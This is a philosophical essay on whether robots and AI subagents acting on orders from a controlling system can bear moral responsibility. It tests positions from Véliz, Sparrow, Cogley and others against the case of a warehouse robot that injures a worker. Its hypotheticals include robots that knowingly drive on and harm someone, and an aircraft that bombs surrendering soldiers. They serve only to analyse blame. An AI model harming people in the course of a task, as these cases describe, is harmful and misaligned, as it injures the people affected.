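# Whether a robot directed by a superior system can be morally responsible for what it does

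## The directed robot and the conditions of responsibility

Many robots and software agents take orders from a larger system that they belong to. A cargo robot in a warehouse drives where the fleet software sends it. An AI model may search a set of files because another AI model gave it the task. In this section, "subunit" means such a robot or agent, and "controlling system" means the artificial system that gives it orders. When a subunit does harm while following orders, the candidates for blame are the subunit itself, the controlling system, and the people who built and run them.

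Most philosophers think the subunit does not belong on that list, at least today. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023), most agree that current computers are not moral agents, in the sense of beings that can bear moral responsibility and so be blamed or credited for what they do. They agree much less on why, which matters because only some of the reasons would still apply to a more capable robot.

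### The robot in the aisle

A controlling system orders a cargo robot down a warehouse aisle at full speed. A worker is kneeling there to restock a low shelf, and the robot hits her and breaks her leg. A robotics company designed both the robot and the controlling system, and a logistics firm runs them. The example does not specify whether the controlling system had data showing a person in the aisle.

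Whether it makes sense to blame the robot depends on what sort of robot it is, so the case needs four versions.

The *remote-driven* robot is a chassis with motors and a radio. The controlling system sends every motor command, so the robot, like a toy car, decides nothing about where it goes.

The *rule-bound* robot receives a coarser command, a destination and a speed, and turns it into movements by hard-coded rules that it cannot alter or set aside. The rules make it stay clear of the shelving, brake for obstacles and carry out every valid order. The designers ranked obedience above braking.

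The *discretionary* robot gets a goal and works out the means. It chooses its own path through the aisle and can report obstacles, but it defers to the controlling system on goals. If the system confirms the order after a report, the robot carries it out. Here it detects an obstacle, reports it, receives the confirmation and drives on.

The *judging* robot understands that carrying out the order will injure someone. It can refuse, yet it drives anyway. Whether any existing machine understands anything in this sense is disputed, but the robot in this example is assumed to.

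### Four senses of "responsible"

The engineer who reads the logs, the firm's insurer and the worker's family may all ask who is responsible for the broken leg, but mean different things by the question. H. L. A. Hart, a British philosopher of law, illustrated this with a story that Johnson retells in *Responsibility*. A sea captain gets drunk every night of a voyage and loses his ship with all aboard. As captain, he was responsible for the passengers' safety. His drinking was responsible for the wreck, though he said the winter storms were. The courts held him responsible in criminal and civil proceedings. He is also morally responsible for the deaths. The story uses "responsible" in several senses, including one that can apply to a storm and another that can apply only to a person.

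Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not blame is fitting. In Johnson's example, a driver has a heart attack, runs a stop sign and causes a crash, but she has done nothing blameworthy. All four robots are causally responsible for the worker's injury, as are the controlling system and whoever scheduled the delivery.

Role responsibility covers the duties that come with a position. The shift supervisor may have a duty to keep people out of aisles where robots run, and the designers have duties of their own. Having a function does not give a robot duties, since a forklift also has a function but has no duties. To hold a role that carries duties, the robot would presumably have to be able to understand what the role requires, and only the judging version comes close to that.

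Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment, and it can exist without moral blame. Johnson explains that under strict liability, a company may have to pay for harm from a defective product even though it did everything possible to make the product safe. The logistics firm might therefore owe the worker money even if nobody in the firm did anything wrong.

From here on, "responsibility" means moral responsibility, which is being a fitting target of praise or blame for an action. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, illustrates how this differs from causal responsibility with a guest who knocks over a vase at a party. The guest caused the breakage whether or not he meant to, but it would be right for the host to resent him only if, say, he did it on purpose and out of malice.

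The word "fitting" matters here because people will blame almost anything. In a 1995 study by Friedman and Millett, 21 per cent of participants held a computer morally responsible for wrong decisions in two scenarios, one about radiation treatment and one about job applications. Hellström cites the result in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* (2012), where he treats responsibility as something that people assign to others, in degrees, according to the norms they live by. If he is right, surveys like this are direct evidence of who or what is responsible. The philosopher P. F. Strawson gave that outlook its best-known form in 1962, when he located responsibility in human practices of resentment, gratitude and forgiveness rather than in some hidden fact about the person. But Tognazzini reports that most of Strawson's successors think he confused holding someone responsible with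 that person's being responsible. On their view, the 21 per cent may just have been mistaken, and the worker in the aisle may curse the robot without its being responsible.

### Control, knowledge and intention

Sources list different conditions for when blame is fitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing gives three that most accounts share: a causal connection to the outcome with some control over it, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. The encyclopedia's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives two, control and awareness. Hellström cites a classical view that moral responsibility consists of causal responsibility plus intention. If freedom counts as part of control, these lists reduce to three conditions: control, knowledge and intention.

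Control requires more than causation, since a storm can cause a wreck without controlling anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets out one standard notion, on which an agent has the relevant control only if it could have done something else. Other philosophers instead require reasons-responsiveness, the ability to recognise reasons, including moral ones, and to act differently when those reasons differ. Carolina Sartorio, whose argument the entry on the epistemic condition reports, holds that a person can be blameworthy even while knowing that she had no alternative, as long as that knowledge plays no part in her decision. On this view, a robot's inability to disobey would not automatically excuse it, because it would also matter whether that inability had anything to do with why it acted as it did.

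The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several kinds of knowledge using a case similar to the warehouse one. John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, it seems, John must be aware of four things: what he is doing (starting a treadmill with Mary on it, not switching on a light), its moral significance, its likely consequences, and his alternatives. Philosophers dispute all four. On moral significance, for instance, some say John must believe that his act is wrong, while others say he need only believe that it will hurt Mary.

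That dispute matters a great deal for robots. A laser scanner that returns "obstacle, four metres" gives the rule-bound robot no awareness of a person or an injury. A robot that represents the obstacle as a human being and predicts a broken leg meets the weaker requirement. It would need a concept of wrongness to meet the stronger one.

Ignorance is not always an excuse. If John works at the gym and threw away the instruction booklet unread, most philosophers would say that his ignorance is his own fault and does not excuse him. A rule-bound robot, unlike the people who chose its sensors, never had the option of finding out more, so it is hard to see how it could be at fault for its ignorance.

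Intention is the hardest of the three conditions to define. Hart's captain never meant to sink his ship, yet people blame him, so responsibility cannot require an intention to harm. It does seem to require that the conduct was something the agent did on purpose, which the driver's heart attack was not. Even the judging robot need not intend the injury. It intends to deliver the cargo and foresees that someone will get hurt.

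With that in hand, the four versions sort roughly as follows.

- The remote-driven robot seems to meet none of the conditions, since whatever control, knowledge or intention the case contains lies outside the chassis.
- The rule-bound robot has control of a thin, mechanical sort, no knowledge beyond its sensor readings, and an intention only if executing an instruction counts as one.
- The discretionary robot controls the means, knows that something is in the way, and pursues a goal on purpose, but it cannot drop the goal and need not know that the obstacle is a person.
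- The judging robot seems to meet all three, provided that its ability to refuse amounts to real freedom even though engineers built the values by which it decides.

Three conditions may also be too few. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä sort the capacities that philosophers have proposed as necessary for moral agency into six classes: intentionality, rationality and action, sentience, autonomy, normative understanding, and sociality and personhood. They intend the list to describe an ordinary human adult and do not claim that every item is required. Still, it shows that the description of the judging robot is incomplete. The robot understands that the worker will get hurt, but the case does not specify whether the robot itself can feel anything.

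### Two meanings of autonomy

The judging robot is more autonomous than the other three, most people would say. Engineers might not.

ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the international standard for the field's terms, defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks from current state and sensing, "without human intervention". The definition doesn't restrict where the tasks come from, so a robot that takes every order from another computer can still be highly autonomous. ISO also counts the control system as part of the robot, and it classes a teleoperated manipulator as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. On a natural reading, then, the robot in the warehouse is the remote-driven chassis together with the software that steers it, and it would be a mistake to blame the chassis, which is only a part of that robot.

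Engineering autonomy is the ability to sense, decide and act without continuous outside control. Even very simple devices can have it. Hellström points out that a thermostat qualifies under a much-cited definition of an autonomous agent, and that a landmine is fully autonomous because it senses its surroundings and acts on them without an operator. He proposes a second measure, "autonomous power", for the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions that a machine can manage on its own. A landmine has very little autonomous power because it can do only one thing in response to one trigger.

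For philosophers, moral autonomy is governing oneself by values and goals that one can examine and revise. Gerald Dworkin, whom Hakli and Mäkelä quote, calls it a capacity "to reflect critically upon one's first-order preferences and desires", and to endorse or change them in light of higher-order ones. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he grows uneasy, begins to question what he is fighting for, gives up nearly all his beliefs and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we can even imagine the same story about a robot.

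The discretionary robot could run the whole night shift with nobody in the building, and so have a great deal of engineering autonomy, but it has no moral autonomy because it never considers whether cargo is worth moving. The reverse is also possible, since a prisoner in shackles goes only where the guards take him but can still decide that his old life was wrong.

People can easily confuse the two meanings of autonomy. Hellström describes a 2006 experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people judged a delivery robot that made mistakes. In one condition, the robot asked a human for confirmation at one phase of the job; in the other, it decided for itself whether to continue. Participants found the robot more responsible and more blameworthy when it decided for itself. But the two conditions differed only in engineering autonomy. Neither robot could question its errand, so participants assigned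 more blame on the basis of a property that, on the philosophers' account, does not justify blame by itself. Hellström instead takes the result as a sign that people will blame robots more as their autonomous power grows, and that forecast may be correct.

### Who directs whom in practice

In 2012, Hellström distinguished two arrangements in plans for military drones. In the "mothership" design, one aircraft launches a large number of drones, coordinates and controls them, and recovers them in the air. The warehouse fleet in the example is organised the same way. A swarm has no central controller, and each unit decides for itself what to do. Orders from above can therefore hardly excuse what a unit does, though it may still be following fixed rules. If a swarm of simple units injures someone, the result may be a responsibility gap, a harm that seems to call for blame although nobody meets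 the conditions for it.

In the newest arrangement, which involves no machinery, one AI model hands tasks to others. In March the programmer Willison (2026) listed seven coding tools with this feature, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and others. *Create custom subagents*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool Claude Code, explains that the main model, Claude, compares a task with the written descriptions of the available subagents and delegates it to one that matches. The subagent works independently and returns its results. It has its own instructions, its own permissions and a limited set of tools. One built-in subagent, which searches code, cannot edit files.

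OpenAI's version gives the main model more ways to manage its subagents. According to OpenAI's *Multi-agent* documentation, the main model can create a subagent with an initial task, send it messages, assign it follow-up work and wait for an update. It can also interrupt a subagent. In OpenAI's example, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, two subagents review release notes and the main agent combines their findings. In May 2026 OpenAI's *Subagents* page told users that Codex, its coding tool, did not start subagents automatically, so a person had to ask for them. By September OpenAI was describing a setting called Ultra, at which ChatGPT may delegate suitable work without being asked. At that setting a person sets the overall goal but may never see the order that a given subagent receives.

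These subagents look most like the discretionary robot because they take their goals from above, choose the means and report back. Models that decline harmful requests have at least the outward behaviour of the judging robot. But information is divided unusually between a subagent and its parent model. Anthropic explains that each subagent runs in a fresh conversation and returns only its final message to the parent. If that message omits something, the parent may direct the next step without it, just as fleet software may send an order without the scanner reading that would have shown a worker kneeling. The subagent may likewise lack information it needs that the parent has.

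There are four main positions on cases like these. The first treats the robot as only an instrument. The second holds that outside programming and direction would remove a robot's responsibility even if it had every ability a person has. The third holds that the right abilities are enough for responsibility, wherever they came from. The fourth assigns some or all of the responsibility to the larger whole to which the robot belongs. These positions disagree about whether following fixed rules excuses the robot, whether an order from above does, what the controlling system and the people behind it are responsible for, and how to determine each party's share.

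## The view that the robot is only an instrument

On the first view, none of the four robots is responsible for the worker's broken leg, because none has the kind of mind that responsibility requires. Each robot is a tool, however sophisticated, and the blame belongs to the people who designed, ran and supervised it. The controlling system is also a tool, so blaming it would be the same mistake. Some defenders of this view say the robots lack consciousness, others say they lack intentions of their own, and others say they lack the capacity to suffer when punished.

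### The argument from consciousness

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, draws on the zombies of philosophy of mind, which are imaginary physical copies of people that behave exactly as people do but have no experiences. A zombie that touches a hot stove screams and pulls its hand away but feels no pain. She argues that robots and algorithms are partial zombies because they do some of what people do, such as choosing job candidates, but feel nothing.

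1. A being is morally responsible only if it can act for moral reasons.
2. Acting for moral reasons requires understanding what it is to harm someone.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can understand that.
4. Robots feel neither.
5. So robots are not morally responsible.

Most of the dispute is about whether understanding harm requires feeling. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. If the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it moved for the woman's reason. The judging robot might likewise store "worker's pain" as an item on a list, with a number for its weight, but Véliz does not consider such an item a value. She thinks some experience of pain and pleasure is enough, even if the robot does not know what a broken leg feels like, just as someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

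Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, starts from a more traditional account, on which a moral agent must choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. Himma thinks it is reasonable to suppose that free choice and knowing right from wrong both depend on consciousness, although it is not on that list. In *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, a US Army Research Laboratory note, St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018) report that Himma defends the point elsewhere with a version of John Searle's Chinese Room. In that thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols. Searle concluded that following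 such rules is not understanding.

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) replies by imagining a team that sets out to build a robot with every ability a moral agent needs but cannot give it consciousness, meaning felt experience of any kind. She thinks the team could succeed. The concept of pain has a first-person part, which is how pain feels, and a third-person part, which includes the knowledge that people in pain want it to stop and that causing it is bad. People use the third-person part when they think about someone else's pain, and a robot could have all of it. Moral understanding, on the account she adopts, consists of the abilities to follow an explanation of why something is wrong, give one in one's own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar but new case. These abilities don't seem to require feeling.

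Véliz would answer that a being with no feeling at all has no experience from which to understand what others feel. Semler doubts that a little feeling helps as much as this suggests. Feeling ordinary sadness does not teach someone what depression is like, and people know it is wrong to hurt an octopus even though they cannot imagine what it feels.

The octopus example weakens Véliz's argument less than it seems to, because people who cannot imagine the octopus's pain still know from their own what sort of thing pain is, and Véliz asks for no more than that. Semler concedes that the people in her examples are conscious, and that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her conclusion is partly speculative. But a robot might know that a broken leg hurts, that the worker badly wants to avoid it, and that this counts against driving on, without knowing how the pain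 feels. Semler's argument still leaves Véliz to explain why this gap should make blame unfitting, when the robot already has all the information it needs to stop.

She also argues that programmers can give a robot only stand-ins for moral reasons. A robot programmed not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate a child, and programmers who added an exception for vaccines would still have to write every other exception. Semler, replying to a similar argument, says that this is a fault in how engineers program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness. Her argument also seems weaker against systems that learn from examples than against hand-written rules.

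### Toddlers, psychopaths and companies

Toddlers feel pain, but nobody holds them responsible in the way adults are. Semler attributes this to their lack of moral concepts. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, similarly excuses a child because the child does not fully know what harm is. Starting to feel pain would therefore not be enough to make a cargo robot responsible. This is consistent with Véliz's view, which is only that feeling is necessary for responsibility, not that it is sufficient.

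Véliz uses psychopaths to argue that intelligence is not enough for moral agency either. They can be highly intelligent and report what other people think is wrong, but they feel no guilt or sympathy, and several philosophers deny that they are full moral agents. Semler suggests that they may be responsible and simply bad. If they are not responsible, the reason may be poor self-control rather than a lack of sympathy. Psychopaths differ from other people in both respects, so they are a poor test of which one matters.

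Companies are a harder case for Véliz. Courtenage describes a chemicals company that dumps untreated waste into a river to save money. He argues that a suitably organised company can meet the conditions of control, intention and knowledge through its structure. Such a company can list its options, rank them by policies that include a notion of harm, choose one and act on it. People blame such companies and courts fine them, although companies feel nothing. If only beings that feel can be responsible, this blame is either a mistake or shorthand for blaming particular managers. Courtenage thinks the second explanation fails where the decision needed collective assent and policy bound everyone who took part.

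The best reply for Véliz is that a company is made of people, and people feel. Semler acknowledges that a defender could say this. The reply limits what the example of companies can show about a cargo robot, which has no conscious members. The example suggests that a responsible agent need not itself be conscious, but not that responsibility can exist without any consciousness at all.

### The argument from intention

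Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems*, does not rest her case on feeling. She holds that the behaviour of computer systems meets four of the five conditions in the traditional account of moral agency but cannot meet the remaining one:

1. A moral agent acts from intentions to act, and these arise from its freedom.
2. Computer systems have no mental states. Even if something in them counted as a mental state, it would not be an intention arising from freedom.
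3. So computer systems are not moral agents.

Johnson nevertheless distinguishes computers from boulders. Computer systems have intentionality, the philosophical term for being about or directed at something, which is different from intending to act. The robot's map is about the warehouse and its routines are directed at deliveries. A boulder that rolls onto the worker's leg is not directed at anything. Johnson concludes that computers should not fall outside morality as natural objects do. We can ask what the robot's makers designed it to do and whether they should have, which we cannot ask about a boulder.

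Whether robots have mental states depends on what mental states are. On Semler's reading of the most popular theories, a belief represents the world or guides behaviour in the right way, a desire is whatever combines with a belief to produce action, and an intention is something like a plan. None of these has to involve a feeling. A teacher who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard usually has no feeling of wanting it. By that standard, the discretionary robot already has simple mental states, because it represents the aisle and plans a path through it. Courtenage applies much the same standard to companies, so anyone who thinks the chemicals company intended to dump its waste needs a reason to deny that the robot has intentions too.

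The stronger part of Johnson's case concerns freedom. Himma holds that a free agent must at least be the direct cause of its own behaviour. A man whom someone else injects with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, for example, has not freely chosen what he does. The remote-driven robot fails this test because the controlling system sends every motor command. The discretionary robot arguably passes it when choosing a route, since its own computations select the path.

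Véliz also requires moral autonomy, which a self-driving car lacks because it cannot decide that it would rather see the countryside than take its owner to work. She wrote in 2021 that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it. That no longer fits how algorithms outwardly behave, because users now routinely get language models to change course by giving them reasons in ordinary words. Véliz could reply that the words act on the model as an instruction and not as a reason. But she means by a reason something that matters to the agent, so this reply depends on the argument from consciousness.

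One could instead say that a robot is unfree because people designed it and set its aims. This objection would apply however much the robot thought or felt.

### The argument from punishment

Robert Sparrow's 2007 paper *Killer Robots* is about autonomous weapons. Zac Cogley, a philosopher who rejects its conclusion, sets out the argument in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*. In outline:

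1. To hold someone responsible is to hold that blame or praise, and so punishment or reward, would be appropriate.
2. Nothing that cannot suffer can be a fitting subject of punishment.
3. Robots cannot suffer.
4. So robots are not responsible.

Sparrow grants that an advanced machine may have goals of its own, which people could frustrate by confining or destroying it. He does not count that as punishment, because punishment requires suffering that would deeply trouble the punishers if the robot turned out to be innocent. Véliz similarly argues that locking a robot in a cell would only look like punishment, since losing freedom punishes only a being that values freedom.

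St Amant and colleagues raise the problem of how to tell which robot to blame, which is especially awkward for fleets. The warehouse may have many robots running the same software. If the firm updates all of them after the accident, and the update counts as blame, most of the blame falls on robots that hurt nobody. The robot that hit the worker may have a new software version by the time anyone examines it. It may also make its decisions partly on a server that the other robots share.

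Sparrow's first premise ties responsibility to punishment too closely. A soldier who commits a war crime and dies an hour later can no longer be punished, but she is still to blame. Companies are a problem for the second premise, because a fine seems to punish a company even though the company does not suffer. A defender can again point to the people behind the company, who feel the loss.

### Cogley's war-crime case

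In Sparrow's example, an AI-controlled aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly indicated that they want to surrender. The programmers may have taken all reasonable care and warned of the risk, the commanding officer did not choose the target, and the robot cannot suffer. Sparrow argues that if nobody deserves punishment for such a serious wrong, it is unjust to deploy the weapon.

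As Cogley describes the case, the robot was ordered only to carry out reconnaissance, but it came under fire and fired back. The soldiers then tried to surrender, and all of them have put down their arms and are waving white flags. The robot knows that enemy troops recently faked a surrender and then attacked, and it means to kill these soldiers. It feels no pain, but it has what Cogley calls machine guilt, a state that represents that it has done wrong, and how seriously, and makes it revise its moral assessment of such actions. Cogley thinks engineers will have to build something like this because robots that work among people will make mistakes and need to learn from criticism.

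On Cogley's account, a wrongdoer deserves blame when blame can serve its purposes. One purpose is to mark an act as wrong, which the bombing was. Another is to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge the fault, which this robot can do by reporting that it is revising its assessments. So the robot deserves blame within its military domain. Cogley accepts that punishment by definition does harm, so he uses "punishment*" for destroying or disabling a robot in a way that condemns what it did. He argues that if ordinary punishment deters, teaches and restores trust, punishment* could too. He suggests that people who object that the robot would not be hurt may simply want to see wrongdoers in pain.

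The case for blame is stronger than the case for punishment. Cogley admits that engineers could build robots that correct themselves as soon as someone tells them they did wrong. Disabling such a robot would teach it nothing that a message could not. Even the case for blame depends on whether the robot's acknowledgement of wrongdoing is worth anything. St Amant and colleagues point out that when a wrongdoer says he regrets an act and will not repeat it, people may believe him and still want him to care. If caring requires feeling, Cogley's view is still open to the argument from consciousness.

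He also cites a 2012 experiment by Kahn and colleagues, in which a humanoid robot called Robovie judged a game. Players had to find seven items, and Robovie insisted they had found only five, no matter how many they had found. Afterwards 65 per cent of them held the robot accountable to some degree, while none said the same of a vending machine. But the experimenters were controlling Robovie from out of sight. The robot made no decisions, though 71 per cent of the players believed it was operating on its own. The result may predict how people will treat robots, but it is poor evidence that the robots are responsible.

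Cogley's robot acted on its own initiative, so the case does not directly apply to a robot that follows orders. Suppose the officer had ordered it to bomb the column. If the robot could not recognise a surrender, it could not have taken the surrender into account, and Cogley says it would be wrong to deploy such a robot where it has to make moral distinctions. If it recognised the white flags and reported them, but had to obey once the officer repeated the order, blaming the robot would achieve little, even on Cogley's account. It could agree that the bombing was wrong and revise its assessment, but it would still bomb the next column if ordered to. Preventing that would require a change in the officer or in the rule that the robot must obey. Cogley's argument does apply if the robot was able to refuse, because criticism could lead it to refuse next time. The officer could also be to blame,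 since Cogley allows that several parties can be responsible for one wrong.

### The four robots and what would refute the view

The instrument view is easiest to accept for the remote-driven and rule-bound robots, but it also applies to the discretionary robot. On this view, that robot's report of an obstacle matters because it affects what the people running the system knew or could have known, and the robot deserves neither credit nor blame for it.

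The judging robot is a harder case because the example assumes that it understands the injury it is about to cause. If Véliz is right, it can understand that only if it can feel. James Moor distinguishes machines that can identify ethical problems and work out solutions from machines that also have consciousness and free will. Véliz objects that nothing could identify and solve ethical problems without consciousness. In her view, then, a judging robot that feels nothing is impossible, and a machine that seemed to be one would only be behaving as if it understood.

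A drawback of the view is that nobody is to blame when the designers and operators took every reasonable precaution. Cogley reports that Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that outcome for properly engineered weapons, as people do for bridges. If engineers rightly built a bridge to withstand a once-in-500-years rain and it fails in a once-in-1,000-years one, no one is blameworthy. Véliz worries more that blaming robots could let careless designers escape blame. That is a good reason to examine the people first, but it doesn't show that the robot isn't responsible, since it could be responsible even if saying so had bad effects.

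No improvement in a robot's behaviour would refute Véliz's argument from consciousness, because the zombies in it behave exactly like people but feel nothing. Evidence that a robot feels pleasure and pain would answer her objection. She admits that she cannot prove that algorithms, or rocks, feel nothing, but she puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that algorithms feel. She thinks sentient machines would probably need bodies like ours.

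The same evidence would undermine Sparrow's claim that a robot cannot be a fitting subject of punishment. He anticipated this and replied that such a robot would defeat its purpose, since armies want robots to avoid risking soldiers, and a robot that could suffer would be one more being at risk. Johnson's argument could still hold, because a robot that feels pain might have no aims except those that people gave it.

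## The view that being programmed and directed removes responsibility

Suppose the judging robot can feel pain, understands what a broken leg would mean to the worker, and can reflect on its own values. That would answer Véliz's objection about feeling and Sparrow's about suffering. Some philosophers would still not blame the robot for driving on. They think blame also depends on how an agent got its values, and engineers gave this robot its values.

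### Ann and Beth

The philosopher Alfred Mele illustrated the idea in 1995 with a story that Hakli and Mäkelä quote. Ann does philosophy for twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many other things more, for reasons she has examined over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and brainwashers to give Beth Ann's ranking of values and erase any competing values. Neither woman knows about this. Beth now works as hard as Ann and loves it, and she fully approves of her new way of life when she reflects on it.

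Ann and Beth do not seem to differ in any relevant way in their present thoughts and abilities, but Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. If he is right, moral autonomy depends partly on an agent's history. Responsibility does too, if only an agent with some autonomy can be responsible.

Beth is an imperfect model for a new robot, because the brainwashers took away values she already had and a new robot has none to lose. Mele's definitions also cover agents with no earlier values. He uses "pro-attitudes" for things like values, preferences and desires. A pro-attitude is authentically an agent's own only if she is not compelled to have it, except by compulsion she arranged herself, as when someone pays a hypnotist to make her hate cigarettes. An agent is compelled to have a pro-attitude only if she cannot shed it, meaning that her psychology prevents her from doing anything that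 would let her get rid of it or greatly weaken it. Mele imagines a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable values already in place. He counts these values as compelled, even though the devil did not override any earlier ones.

### Engineering as a history

Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are much like the devil's agent. They grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could build consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on values. But a robot with no objective would do nothing, not even learn, so somebody has to give it one. In reinforcement learning, where a system adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score, the objective is the reward function, the rule that determines the score. Hakli and Mäkelä treat that function as a pro-attitude. It guides what the robot learns and therefore what it later does, and the robot seems unable to shed it. They conclude that the pro-attitude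 is compelled, and that this undermines the robot's responsibility for whatever it does because of it.

Suppose the robotics company trained the judging robot with large rewards for punctual deliveries and small penalties for injuries. The robot sees the worker, knows it will hurt her, weighs that against being late, and drives on. Hakli and Mäkelä's reasoning implies that the robot is not to blame, because the priority it acted on came from the company.

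Hakli and Mäkelä wrote cautiously in 2016 that engineering is "closer to" manipulation than to the way real moral agents acquire their capacities. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they argue more firmly that products of engineering cannot be autonomous in the sense that responsibility requires, and so cannot be even partly responsible as members of a group that includes humans.

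Hakli and Mäkelä's argument grew out of Mäkelä's earlier work on groups such as companies, which they describe as "dependent and subordinate agents". People create a company for their own purpose, and that purpose becomes the core of the company's values. They also design the decision procedure by which the company reflects on what to do. The company can act only through its members, who keep control of their own part in each action. Mäkelä concludes that it would be unfair to hold the company morally responsible in its own right.

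Hakli and Mäkelä say this argument does not fully apply to robots, because a finished robot can run without continuous human control, while a group always depends on its members. They therefore appeal to the robot's history instead. But a robot that takes orders is more like a company in this respect than like the independently running machines they have in mind. The remote-driven robot moves only when the controlling system moves it, and the discretionary robot depends on the system for every goal. The older argument about present dependence may therefore suit these robots better than the one about history, though imperfectly, because they depend on another machine, whereas a company depends on people who can be blamed.

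### Orders and design

Many kinds of outside control don't change what a person wants. In one of Courtenage's examples, criminals hold a bank employee's family hostage until he reveals the vault combination, and he knows he would rather not reveal it. Robert Kane, a philosopher of free will, described a less obvious kind, which he called covert nonconstraining control. According to Courtenage, the controllers give someone the beliefs and desires that will make him do what they want. He then does as he likes, without obstruction. The dean controls Beth in this way.

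Courtenage distinguishes two effects that a controller can have on a person. In the first case, of a type Harry Frankfurt made famous, the controller secretly limits a man's options so that everything he can do will hurt a particular woman. He can damage her reputation or empty her bank account, but the controller will step in if he seems about to do something harmless. Courtenage says that this restricts the man's *capacity of choice*, but he can still be responsible if he wanted to hurt her anyway. In the second case, the controller works on the man's mind so that he cannot even conceive of an intention other than hurting her. The same actions are open to him, but the controller has interfered with his *ability to choose*, and Courtenage thinks this removes his responsibility.

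An order usually affects the capacity of choice. For example, "Take aisle five at full speed" rules out aisle six and a slower approach. On Courtenage's distinction, the order does not excuse the judging robot if it cares so much about punctuality that it would have driven down aisle five at full speed anyway. Its design might excuse it if the engineers built it so that it could never form an intention to put a person's safety ahead of a deadline, because they would have fixed its priorities before anyone gave it an order.

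Orders can also mislead the robot as well as narrow its options. The controlling system might tell it that the aisle is empty when it is not. The robot would then act on its own values but do something it would have refused to do had it known the truth. Its excuse would be ignorance, whatever the origin of its values. AI subagents are particularly exposed to being misled in this way because they start from a fresh conversation.

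A robot may also follow an order only because of how it was designed. When the controlling system confirms the order, the discretionary robot drives on because its designers made deference to that system one of its fixed aims, and the order determines only which aisle it takes. Whether an order excuses a robot like this one depends largely on what its designers built in.

Courtenage thinks design always shapes the ability to choose. People build a machine to achieve a goal, and they could not be confident that it would do so if its design left open what it wanted. He concludes that machines are permanently excused from responsibility. Companies also have designs, but he does not excuse them, because their members have free will that the design did not fix. For example, a board can rewrite the company's articles of association because its members have come to care about the environment. In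 his view, manipulation excuses an agent only when it is total, and companies are only partly manipulated. A robot's users, supervisors and maintenance staff are not parts of it in the way that members are parts of a company. Courtenage's argument that companies can be responsible relies on their dependence on their members, which Mäkelä treats as a reason for thinking they cannot be responsible.

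The comparison with covert manipulation has a weak spot. Courtenage says a machine is unaware of its design, as a victim of manipulation is unaware of the manipulator, but engineers could let the judging robot read its own specification. It isn't clear that knowing its design would make a difference. If the dean confessed, Beth might go on working twelve hours a day and even thank him. Secrecy makes the dean's conduct worse, but Beth's excuse seems to depend more on whether she could change her values once she knew what he had done.

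### Pereboom's four cases

If robots are not responsible because something outside them formed their values, people may not be responsible either. The philosopher Derk Pereboom argues for something close to this with four cases about a Professor Plum, who kills a person called White for selfish reasons. In each case, Plum deliberates, can generally regulate his conduct by moral reasons, and does not act from an irresistible desire, but something beyond his control causes his decision. The judging robot can take Plum's place in the first three cases.

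In the *button* case, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and he decides to kill. (In an earlier version, they controlled his mental states from moment to moment.) In the robot version, technicians send the robot a signal as it enters the aisle, and for the next few seconds it gives far more weight to its delivery than to the worker.

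In the *programming* case, the neuroscientists set up Plum's egoistic reasoning at the beginning of his life, much as the robot's makers would set its priorities at the factory.

In the *training* case, Plum's home and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to prevent it. Similarly, the robot's makers could reward it for punctuality over months of practice runs, before it was able to question the training.

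In the *ordinary* case, Plum grew up normally in a deterministic world, where earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. In the warehouse version, the agent must be a human, such as a forklift driver whose genes, parents and previous jobs led her to put speed ahead of a colleague's safety.

Pereboom expects people to excuse Plum in the button case, and he sees no relevant difference between each case and the next. For example, it doesn't seem to matter whether the programming happened a few seconds or forty years before the killing. So Plum is not responsible in the ordinary case either, and neither is the forklift driver.

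Pereboom accepts that result, but Hakli and Mäkelä cannot, because they want to explain why robots differ from people, and they rely on the compatibilist idea that a person can be responsible even if determinism is true. They therefore need a relevant difference between being made in a factory and having an ordinary childhood.

### Is the manipulated agent responsible after all?

Michael McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the manipulation argument*, denies the first step. He takes a "hard line", resisting the attractive judgement that a radically manipulated agent is not responsible. This position becomes more plausible if we go through the cases in reverse order. Most people would blame the forklift driver without finding out whether determinism is true. If nothing important changes from one case to the next, they should also blame the robot with factory priorities, and perhaps even the robot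 that received the signal.

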